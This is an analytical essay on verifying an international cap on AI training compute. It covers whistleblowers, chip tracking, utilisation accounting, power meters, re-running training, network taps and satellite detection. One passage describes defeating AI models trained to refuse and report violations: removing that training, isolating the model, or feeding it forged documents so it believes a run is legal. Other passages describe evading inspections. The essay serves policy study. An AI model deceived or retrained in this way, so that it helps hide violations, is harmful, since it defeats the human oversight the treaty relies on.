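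A company can use the extra productivity to do more work with the same staff, so these figures don't mean that a frontier model needs 45 times fewer people. But a state that cared more about secrecy than speed could use the extra productivity to keep the team small. If 30 people could do in six months what used to take 300 people two years, the number of person-years in which someone might talk would fall from 600 to 15. With a 1% chance of a report per person-year, the chance of at least one report would fall from over 99% to 14%.

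Some jobs will be harder to automate. Baker and colleagues expect that people will still lead the organisations, build and maintain data centres, and oversee the AI systems. Of these people, senior officials are probably the most loyal, while a maintenance worker may not know what the chips are for. Inspectors could tell such workers what to look for, as Melman suggested for missile factories.

Baker and colleagues also suggest that AI systems could replace the missing human whistleblowers. An agreement could require developers to train any AI that does engineering work to refuse to help with violations and to try to report them. A state could remove this training, though the people who removed it would become potential whistleblowers themselves. It could also keep the AI on a closed network, where a report would reach nobody outside, or use forged documents to convince it that the run was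 legal. Even one false alarm per 100,000 tasks could overwhelm inspectors if the AI were widely used. The idea may be more useful for catching a rogue team inside a cooperative company than a government.

### Protection in American and European law

Existing laws protect some AI staff who report to their own authorities. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, forbids developers of the most advanced models to retaliate against certain employees who report a catastrophic risk or a breach of the law. These employees can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a manager, and large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. The protection covers employees who assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, which leaves out most engineers and data centre technicians. An older Californian law protects any employee who reports suspected lawbreaking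 to the government. In May 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a federal bill to protect AI whistleblowers.

A 2019 European Union directive requires member states to ban retaliation against people who report breaches of many EU laws. The AI Act has been one of these laws since 2 August 2026. The EU's AI Office also runs an encrypted online channel for reporting breaches anonymously.

Legislators did not write these laws with a treaty in mind. The Californian law doesn't mention foreign inspectors, and an American engineer who told a Chinese inspector about a secret government training run could go to prison if the run was classified. The European directive likewise leaves national rules on classified information in place. To protect such an engineer, governments would have to exempt reports to inspectors from their secrecy laws.

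The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would cancel any contract terms, including non-disclosure agreements, that restrict protected reports. Mistreating a whistleblower or revealing a protected identity without authorisation would itself violate the treaty. These protections could work well against a company that broke the rules without its government's approval. But a government already hiding a forbidden training run may not worry much about committing a second violation.

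### Staff in an authoritarian state

Whistleblowers are hardest to protect from governments that can imprison them without a fair trial. Portnoy doubted that inspectors could protect anyone from informal punishment, or guarantee that a hostile government would let an informant leave. Scher and Thiergart want states to guarantee asylum and to provide reporting channels that work even under intense surveillance. Asylum is most useful to someone who is already abroad or can travel with their family.

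Some writers in the 1960s were more hopeful. Portnoy cites an argument that autocracies would produce more informants than democracies, presumably because more people resent the government. Another writer thought that idealistic scientists would be the most likely to expose any secret weapons project, unless the state frightened them enough or chose fanatical patriots instead, who were seldom the most creative researchers. A state that needs only 30 people can be much choosier than one that needs 300, particularly if AI supplies some of the creativity.

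Regular visits to the inspectors would hide who had talked only until the inspectors acted on a report. Suppose 1,000 employees visit in a month, and the inspectors then demand access to a building that only 20 of them know about. The government now has 20 suspects. A smaller team would make a report less likely, because fewer people could talk and each would take a greater risk by doing so.

The government could also set traps. It could send staff to fake inspectors or set up a fake reporting website, then arrest anyone who reported a violation. After a few well-publicised arrests, employees might not trust the real channels either. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* suggests that an agreement's enforcers use a similar trick, offering researchers jobs on secret projects that don't exist and catching those who accept. A researcher who received a real offer would then have some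 reason to report it. In an authoritarian state, though, they would also have to consider that their own government might be testing their loyalty.

Inspectors could protect a source by visiting several buildings at once, or by waiting until satellite images gave them another reason to go. But the state might finish the training run while they waited.

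## Checking chips, data centres and computing records

Inspectors who could keep track of every AI chip would depend less on whistleblowers. If a shipment disappeared, they could demand to search for it, and no employee would come under suspicion for talking. Compute-based verification begins with chips because few companies can make them and a state could hide a data centre much more easily than a chip industry. *How to Catch a GPU* explains that TSMC produces almost all of the most advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits.

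### Counting chips and keeping them in place

Combining suggestions from Baker and colleagues and from Scher and Thiergart, inspectors could follow the chips roughly like this:

1. At the factory, they record an identifier for each chip that is hard to forge.
2. The owners declare where they have installed the chips.
3. Inspectors visit the declared data centres, check a random sample of chips against the declaration, and install tamper-evident cameras that would show chips leaving.
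4. When a chip reaches the end of its life, inspectors watch the owner destroy it.

The sample can be fairly small. If a state has removed 100 of the 10,000 chips at a site, inspectors who ask to see 300 chips at random have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. Scher and Thiergart think states could start such inspections immediately, because the inspections require access but no new technology. They also take a lot of work. Chip companies used to have employees follow a production run from the factory to its destination, a practice that Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes as expensive and open to abuse.

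Chips that companies have already sold are harder to find. *How to Catch a GPU* cites figures from the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Investigators could probably trace many of the rest, but roughly a million might remain unaccounted for. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't show which building it is in, and the large sites that Epoch AI has located hold only about 15% of the chips.

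Smugglers sold some of the missing chips. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) quotes an estimate that smugglers took over 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025, despite American export controls. If each were as powerful as an H100 and they all worked together, they could reach the draft treaty's cap of 10^24 operations in about 40 minutes. The chips are probably scattered among many owners, but a government planning to cheat could collect them before an agreement came into force.

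### Asking a chip where it is

Software could check a chip's location from a distance. A server at a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means that the chip is at most 1,500 km away. A cheat can delay the reply, which makes the chip seem further away, but can't speed it up. According to *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a report by the think tank IAPS, adding such software looks feasible and fairly cheap. The weak point is the secret digital key the chip uses to sign its replies. Anyone who extracted the key could have another machine answer from a permitted place.

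Critics also object that knowing a chip's location reveals little about its use. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* points out that a chip in Singapore might serve an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) would therefore also check who buys or rents the chips and whether they use them for a forbidden purpose. They focus on methods that could be in place in about a year, and think the same methods could help monitor an international agreement.

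In the United States, location checks are still only a proposal. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require security mechanisms on exported AI chips and make exporters report signs of diversion, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. The bill was still before Congress in mid-November 2026. As drafted, it would allow checks by site inspection, company attestation or signals from the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The semiconductor industry's association called the requirements "potentially infeasible", but Representative Bill Foster, who supports the bill, says Nvidia's staff privately told him they could meet them. American authorities have meanwhile hidden tracking devices in some shipments, according to Reason's *Trump's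 Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025), which cites Reuters.

### Accounting for one data centre

Once inspectors know how many chips a data centre has, they can estimate how much work the chips could have done and compare it with the work that the laboratory declared:

unexplained computation = chips × time × peak speed × utilisation − verified work

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that goes into useful work. Suppose inspectors want to account for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, of computing on a laboratory's 10,000 H100s. An H100 can perform up to about 2 × 10^15 operations a second in 8-bit arithmetic, and Baker and colleagues report that utilisation during training commonly reaches around half.

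1. The chips could have performed 10,000 × 7.8 million × 2 × 10^15 × 0.5, or about 7.8 × 10^25 operations.
2. The inspectors have verified declared work amounting to 7.5 × 10^25 operations.
3. About 0.3 × 10^25 operations, or 3 × 10^24, remain unexplained.
4. The draft treaty caps a training run at 10^24, so the laboratory could have secretly trained nearly three models at the cap.

The laboratory may still be honest. If its chips reached 48% of their peak instead of 50%, they could have performed only 7.5 × 10^25 operations, which would leave none unaccounted for. Each percentage point of utilisation corresponds to about 1.6 × 10^24 operations, which is more than the cap. Weather also matters at this scale, as when Meta trained Llama 3 and its chips' speed varied by 1–2% with the time of day.

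The problem grows with the number of chips. A million H100s would perform about 3.2 × 10^28 operations in a year, and a 1% error would be more than 300 times the draft treaty's cap. Separate errors at each data centre would partly cancel out, but the errors would add up if inspectors overestimated what all the chips could achieve. Nervousness shared by a laboratory's whole staff would distort their polygraph results in a similar way.

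Inspectors also have to decide what utilisation to assume. A high figure gives a cheat less room to hide secret work, but honest laboratories with inefficient software will then fail to account for their chips. Baker and colleagues suggest helping these laboratories to improve their software. They accept that measuring chips from outside suits agreements that can tolerate a small undeclared share, but an agreement with a cap of 10^24 could not tolerate one.

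### Power meters and other sensors

Inspectors can try to measure how much computing the chips did instead of assuming a utilisation. Power meters record the energy the chips used, and multiplying it by the number of operations a chip performs per unit of energy gives an estimate of the total operations. A chip's operations per unit of energy depend on the kind of arithmetic, how often the chip fetches data from memory, and its temperature. A few meters could cover a whole building, but inspectors would then have to subtract the power used for cooling and other equipment. Measuring each chip is more precise, but might require new server designs and thousands of sensors.

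Training software often uses energy to repeat a calculation because that is quicker than retrieving the stored result. Someone breaking an agreement could therefore claim that secret work was repetition. The agreement could limit repetition, but that would make honest training less efficient.

Inspectors could also compare moment-to-moment power use with the pattern that the declared work produces on similar chips. A secret run would probably disturb the pattern, but nobody has established how well a state could disguise it.

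Sensors help inspectors check whether all use of the known data centres is accounted for. They can't confirm that the laboratory did the work that inspectors subtracted in the calculation, so inspectors have to verify that separately.

### Re-running samples of the work

A laboratory can save copies of its model at regular intervals during training, along with the code and data it used in between, so that inspectors can re-run parts of the training. Inspectors start from one copy, repeat the training that followed, and check whether the result matches the next copy. The match is usually only approximate because computers round numbers, so chips that add the same numbers in a different order get slightly different totals.

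If a laboratory has forged a share *f* of the intervals and each check exposes a forgery with probability *d*, then *m* random checks will catch at least one with probability

1 − (1 − *fd*)^*m*

If 5% of the intervals were forged, 60 perfect checks would have a 95% chance of catching the laboratory. If each check had only a 50% chance of detecting a forged interval, the overall chance would fall to 78%. This calculation assumes that the checks fail independently. If the laboratory found a type of forgery that the test always accepts, it could use it throughout, and more checks would not help. It might, for example, hide finished results in the training data and have the program load them instead of computing them. Inspectors could make this harder by requiring the code to follow a standard structure.

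The inspectors also need somewhere to do this work. Baker and colleagues propose a "trusted cluster", a small data centre where the inspecting state supplies and guards the chips while the inspected state controls what information leaves. Inspectors could also run safety tests there to check whether a declared model has the required properties. Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing "a tall order".

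### Network taps

Network taps record traffic that can help show that the laboratory made its models as claimed and that no large secret job was running.

To tap everything the chips exchange, engineers would have to redesign some of the hardware closest to the chips, much of it proprietary. Taps further away are easier to install but capture less. The inspected state would also have to leave the data unencrypted or share the encryption key.

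*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a tap on the link between a data centre's clusters and the outside world. Optical splitters with no electronics divide the light in the fibre, so the two sides don't need a processor they both trust. Inspectors can later check the declared data against hashes of the traffic. A gateway device also removes hidden signals, such as messages a state might encode in the timing of the data. The researchers expect that a few engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months. The tap would not help inspectors find undeclared chips.

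### Security features on the chips

Checks built into the chips could in principle be the most precise. A feature called secure boot lets a chip start only with approved basic software. This software could sign a certificate for each job, recording which code, data and model produced the result. Inspectors would learn from complete certificates how a laboratory made its models, what tests the models passed and what else the chips did.

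Manufacturers could deal with hidden data centres as well by building chips that slow down or stop unless they regularly receive permission to run. A smuggled chip would soon be useless. But whoever grants permission could switch off another country's AI for reasons unrelated to the agreement. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown, or letting the inspected state issue its own permissions while inspectors monitor how many it issues.

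These features are probably not secure enough to stop a government. By Intel's count, researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in Intel's and AMD's versions of such technology in 2024. Manufacturers can fix some flaws with new software, but not those in the hardware of chips they have already sold. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

### Finding hidden sites

Satellite images can reveal large data centres by their cooling equipment. *How to Catch a GPU* describes software by Joshua Clymer that recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Ten megawatts can power about 10,000 H100s. A site of that size needs cooling towers or large chillers, which look unusual beside such a small building.

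The table shows how long a hidden site, running at the speed assumed in the worked example, would take to reach each of three caps from different proposals.

| H100s at the site | What a satellite might see | Time to 10^24 operations | Time to 10^25 | Time to 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | A container with ordinary air conditioning | 4 months | 3 years | 300 years |
| 1,000 | Chillers like those on a hospital | 12 days | 4 months | 30 years |
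| 10,000 | Unusually large cooling equipment | 28 hours | 12 days | 3 years |
| 100,000 | A very large industrial site | 3 hours | 28 hours | 4 months |

Under the draft treaty's cap of 10^24 operations, a state could train a forbidden model in a shipping container, so satellites would be of little use for detecting violations. A cap of 10^27 would be much easier to enforce, because a state trying to exceed it quickly would need a site that is difficult to hide. But it would allow models trained with a thousand times as much computation.

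Electricity records are also less useful for finding small sites than large ones. By one estimate, the world has between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, few enough to check individually. But a site with 100 H100s uses about as much power as a medium-sized business, and there are millions of those. All these figures assume that nobody is trying to hide the site.

### What exists in late 2026

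| Method | Question it helps to answer | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips, with cameras | Are there hidden chips or data centres? | Usable now, if states allow access |
| Timing a chip's replies | Are there hidden chips or data centres? | Feasible in software, but keys may not be secure |
| Re-running samples of work | Were the models made as claimed? | A company is building a pilot |
| Safety tests on a trusted cluster | Do the models have the required properties? | Designed, but needs chips that both sides trust |
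| Network taps | Were the models made as claimed? Is all use of known data centres accounted for? | A company is building a pilot |
| Power meters and other sensors | Is all use of known data centres accounted for? | Meters exist, but methods of interpreting them are incomplete |
| Security features on chips | All four, if chips also stop without permission | Limited versions on sale, probably not secure against a state |
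| Satellite images | Are there hidden data centres? | Usable for large sites |

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) agrees that several mechanisms that treaty proposals depend on do not yet exist in a form governments could rely on. These include on-chip meters for computation and cryptographic proof of compliant training.

Two companies have begun practical work. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is combining network taps with re-running on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a trial on two servers with eight H100s each, where an independent team tries to defeat the checks. Lucid does not see the team's plan in advance, and has agreed that the results will be published even if they are bad. This is a good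 way to test verification, but the draft treaty would let anyone keep sixteen chips undeclared, and a government would want to see the methods work on thousands.

Funding has also been limited. Baker and colleagues list $4.1 million in 2024 grants for one family of tamper-resistant monitoring devices, and expected funders to spend another $2–10 million on hardware mechanisms after a 2025 announcement. Political interest has since grown. In July 2026, over 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. The think tank IFP recommends that the government use its dialogue with China to prepare verification measures.

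*Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from Oxford, concludes that states could verify compliance with rules on data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. They would have to install special monitoring hardware and build a data centre that both sides had checked. This seems plausible, but the few years would count from the start of such an effort, and no government has announced one.

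### Scattered runs and better algorithms

A state could make a training run harder to spot by spreading it over many small sites. Scher and Thiergart therefore prefer tracking chips to searching for buildings, because inspectors can notice that a chip is missing without knowing where it went. For declared chips, they suggest limiting the connections between groups. For instance, 128 chips could exchange data quickly with each other but only slowly with chips outside the group. The group could still be used to answer users' questions, but couldn't efficiently join a larger training run. Such limits would also make the unexplained operations in the accounting example less dangerous, because the state couldn't easily combine them. The limits would become less effective if researchers learned to train models over slow connections.

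Better algorithms are harder to deal with. If they keep cutting the computation needed to train a given model threefold each year, a cap that starts at 10^27 operations would have to fall to 10^24 in a little over six years to rule out the same models. Inspectors would then have to look for data centres the size of shipping containers rather than large industrial sites. Some models also become more capable without further training when they use more computation to answer a question. Baker and colleagues doubt that states can keep a given ability out of everyone's reach forever. They see verification as a way to watch the most advanced models and gain time to prepare defences.

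Hardware checks help least with forbidden research that needs little computation. Taps or certificates on every monitored chip might reveal a banned experiment run on those chips, but not one run on an ordinary computer.

### Inspections that expose secrets

Early in 1963 the Soviet Union offered to accept three inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, but every inspection was also a chance to spy. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests.

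In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) expects the same difficulty with AI. A data centre may serve customers, scientists and the military at once. Inspectors checking a training run there might learn how fast a state can mobilise its chips, where its bottlenecks are and how its best laboratory organises its work. If the state restricts access to protect this information, more doubt remains about its compliance, and opponents of the agreement can use that doubt to demand further access.

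The usual reply is that technology can separate evidence of compliance from secrets. Harack (2026) argues in *AI Verification* that new tools could make agreements credible without exposing the secrets of states or companies. For instance, inspectors might receive only a yes or no for each test run on a trusted cluster. A model can take up terabytes, so nobody could steal one through these answers.

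Daley accepts that these methods help, but warns that many harmless answers can together reveal sensitive information. A series of reports on chip use might show how often a laboratory runs experiments, especially to someone who also has satellite images and job advertisements. Future AI systems may extract more from the same records than anyone can today. Better analysis could therefore make a state less willing to share data, even as it makes cheating easier to detect.

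Daley proposes that independent experts test how much each method reveals, that the inspected state be allowed to check what inspectors keep, and that joint trials start before governments commit to positions. This approach seems more useful than promising perfect secrecy, which no method can deliver. These steps would not settle how much risk a government should accept, just as seismology did not settle whether three inspections were enough.

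### Errors that both sides can check

Errors in counting chips are easier to correct than errors in judging people. If American and Chinese inspectors disagree about how many chips are in a room, they can count them again together. They can also rerun a known program on the same chips and measure its power use again. A first polygraph test, however, may change how an engineer reacts to a second. Even if the two results agree, inspectors have no way to check them directly against what the engineer is thinking.

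Repeating a measurement doesn't remove a mistake that both sides share, such as a wrong estimate of utilisation. But the two sides can test the estimate on other chips, whereas inspectors seldom find out which engineers were lying. A miscount also harms fewer people than a wrong lie-detector result, because the laboratory has to explain a gap in its records but no individual has failed a test.

Hardware checks still depend on people. Inspectors have to choose samples, watch cameras and resist bribes. Chip designers know about weaknesses that outsiders may never find, and an inspecting state has to trust someone who understands them. In the dispute over the Chip Security Act, lawmakers needed Nvidia's engineers to tell them whether tracking was possible. The American office that enforces export controls is very short of resources, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the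 new export control battleground*, and location reports would be of little use if nobody followed them up.

### From a tip to an inspection

Suppose an engineer tells inspectors during a routine visit that colleagues have moved servers to Norvale. The inspectors could check the register for missing chips, study satellite images and ask about the town's electricity use.

Suppose the chance of a hidden data centre in Norvale was 1% before the tip (all figures here are invented). If the tip multiplies the odds by ten and an unexplained 10-megawatt load multiplies them by ten again, the chance rises to about 50%. This assumes the two pieces of evidence are independent, which they would not be if the engineer had noticed the new power line and guessed. Neither would be convincing alone, but together they would probably justify a challenge inspection.

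Under the draft treaty, inspectors should have access within 24 hours of a challenge. A hidden site with 10,000 H100s would take only 28 hours to reach the cap, so inspectors would often arrive too late to stop the run. They could still find evidence, because although the state could erase its files in minutes, removing the site's 1,250 servers overnight would be difficult and conspicuous. Finding the chips would be enough to show a violation, whatever they had computed, because the draft treaty bans undeclared clusters of more than sixteen H100s.

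Getting permission to inspect may be the greatest obstacle. The Chemical Weapons Convention has allowed challenge inspections since 1997, but no country has requested one. AMC Insights (2026), from Uppsala University, argues that states seldom accuse a country that has a powerful ally. It proposes that unexplained signs of computing should trigger an inspection automatically, so that no government has to accuse another. This could also protect the engineer, because the state would not know whether a person or a power meter had prompted the visit. But because of the measurement errors described earlier, the trigger would have to tolerate large discrepancies, or inspectors would constantly visit honest laboratories.

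### Ambiguous findings

Inspectors will often find something that proves neither guilt nor innocence. They might arrive in Norvale to find an empty hall with new cooling equipment, which the owner says is for a frozen-food warehouse. Baker and colleagues suggest a series of responses, each more costly than the last:

1. *Ask for an explanation.* A permanent commission of experts from both sides could settle misunderstandings before they became public disputes, as similar bodies have done in arms control.
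2. *Investigate more closely.* Inspectors could interview more staff and check more chips at the places in doubt. The expense also gives the state a reason to keep better records.
3. *Use more intrusive methods.* Tests could reveal more than a yes or a no. The laboratory's own employees could examine the relevant declarations first, and foreign inspectors would read its code only as a last resort.
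4. *Demand a pause.* The state would switch off some or all of its declared data centres during the investigation.
5. *Impose part of a penalty.* The other parties could respond to strong but incomplete evidence with a reduced punishment.

A pause would be expensive for an honest state and would not stop a training run at a site that inspectors had not found. The partial penalty is meant for a state that commits many small, ambiguous violations that add up to a large one. It would discourage this strategy, but it would sometimes also punish a state that was merely bad at keeping records.
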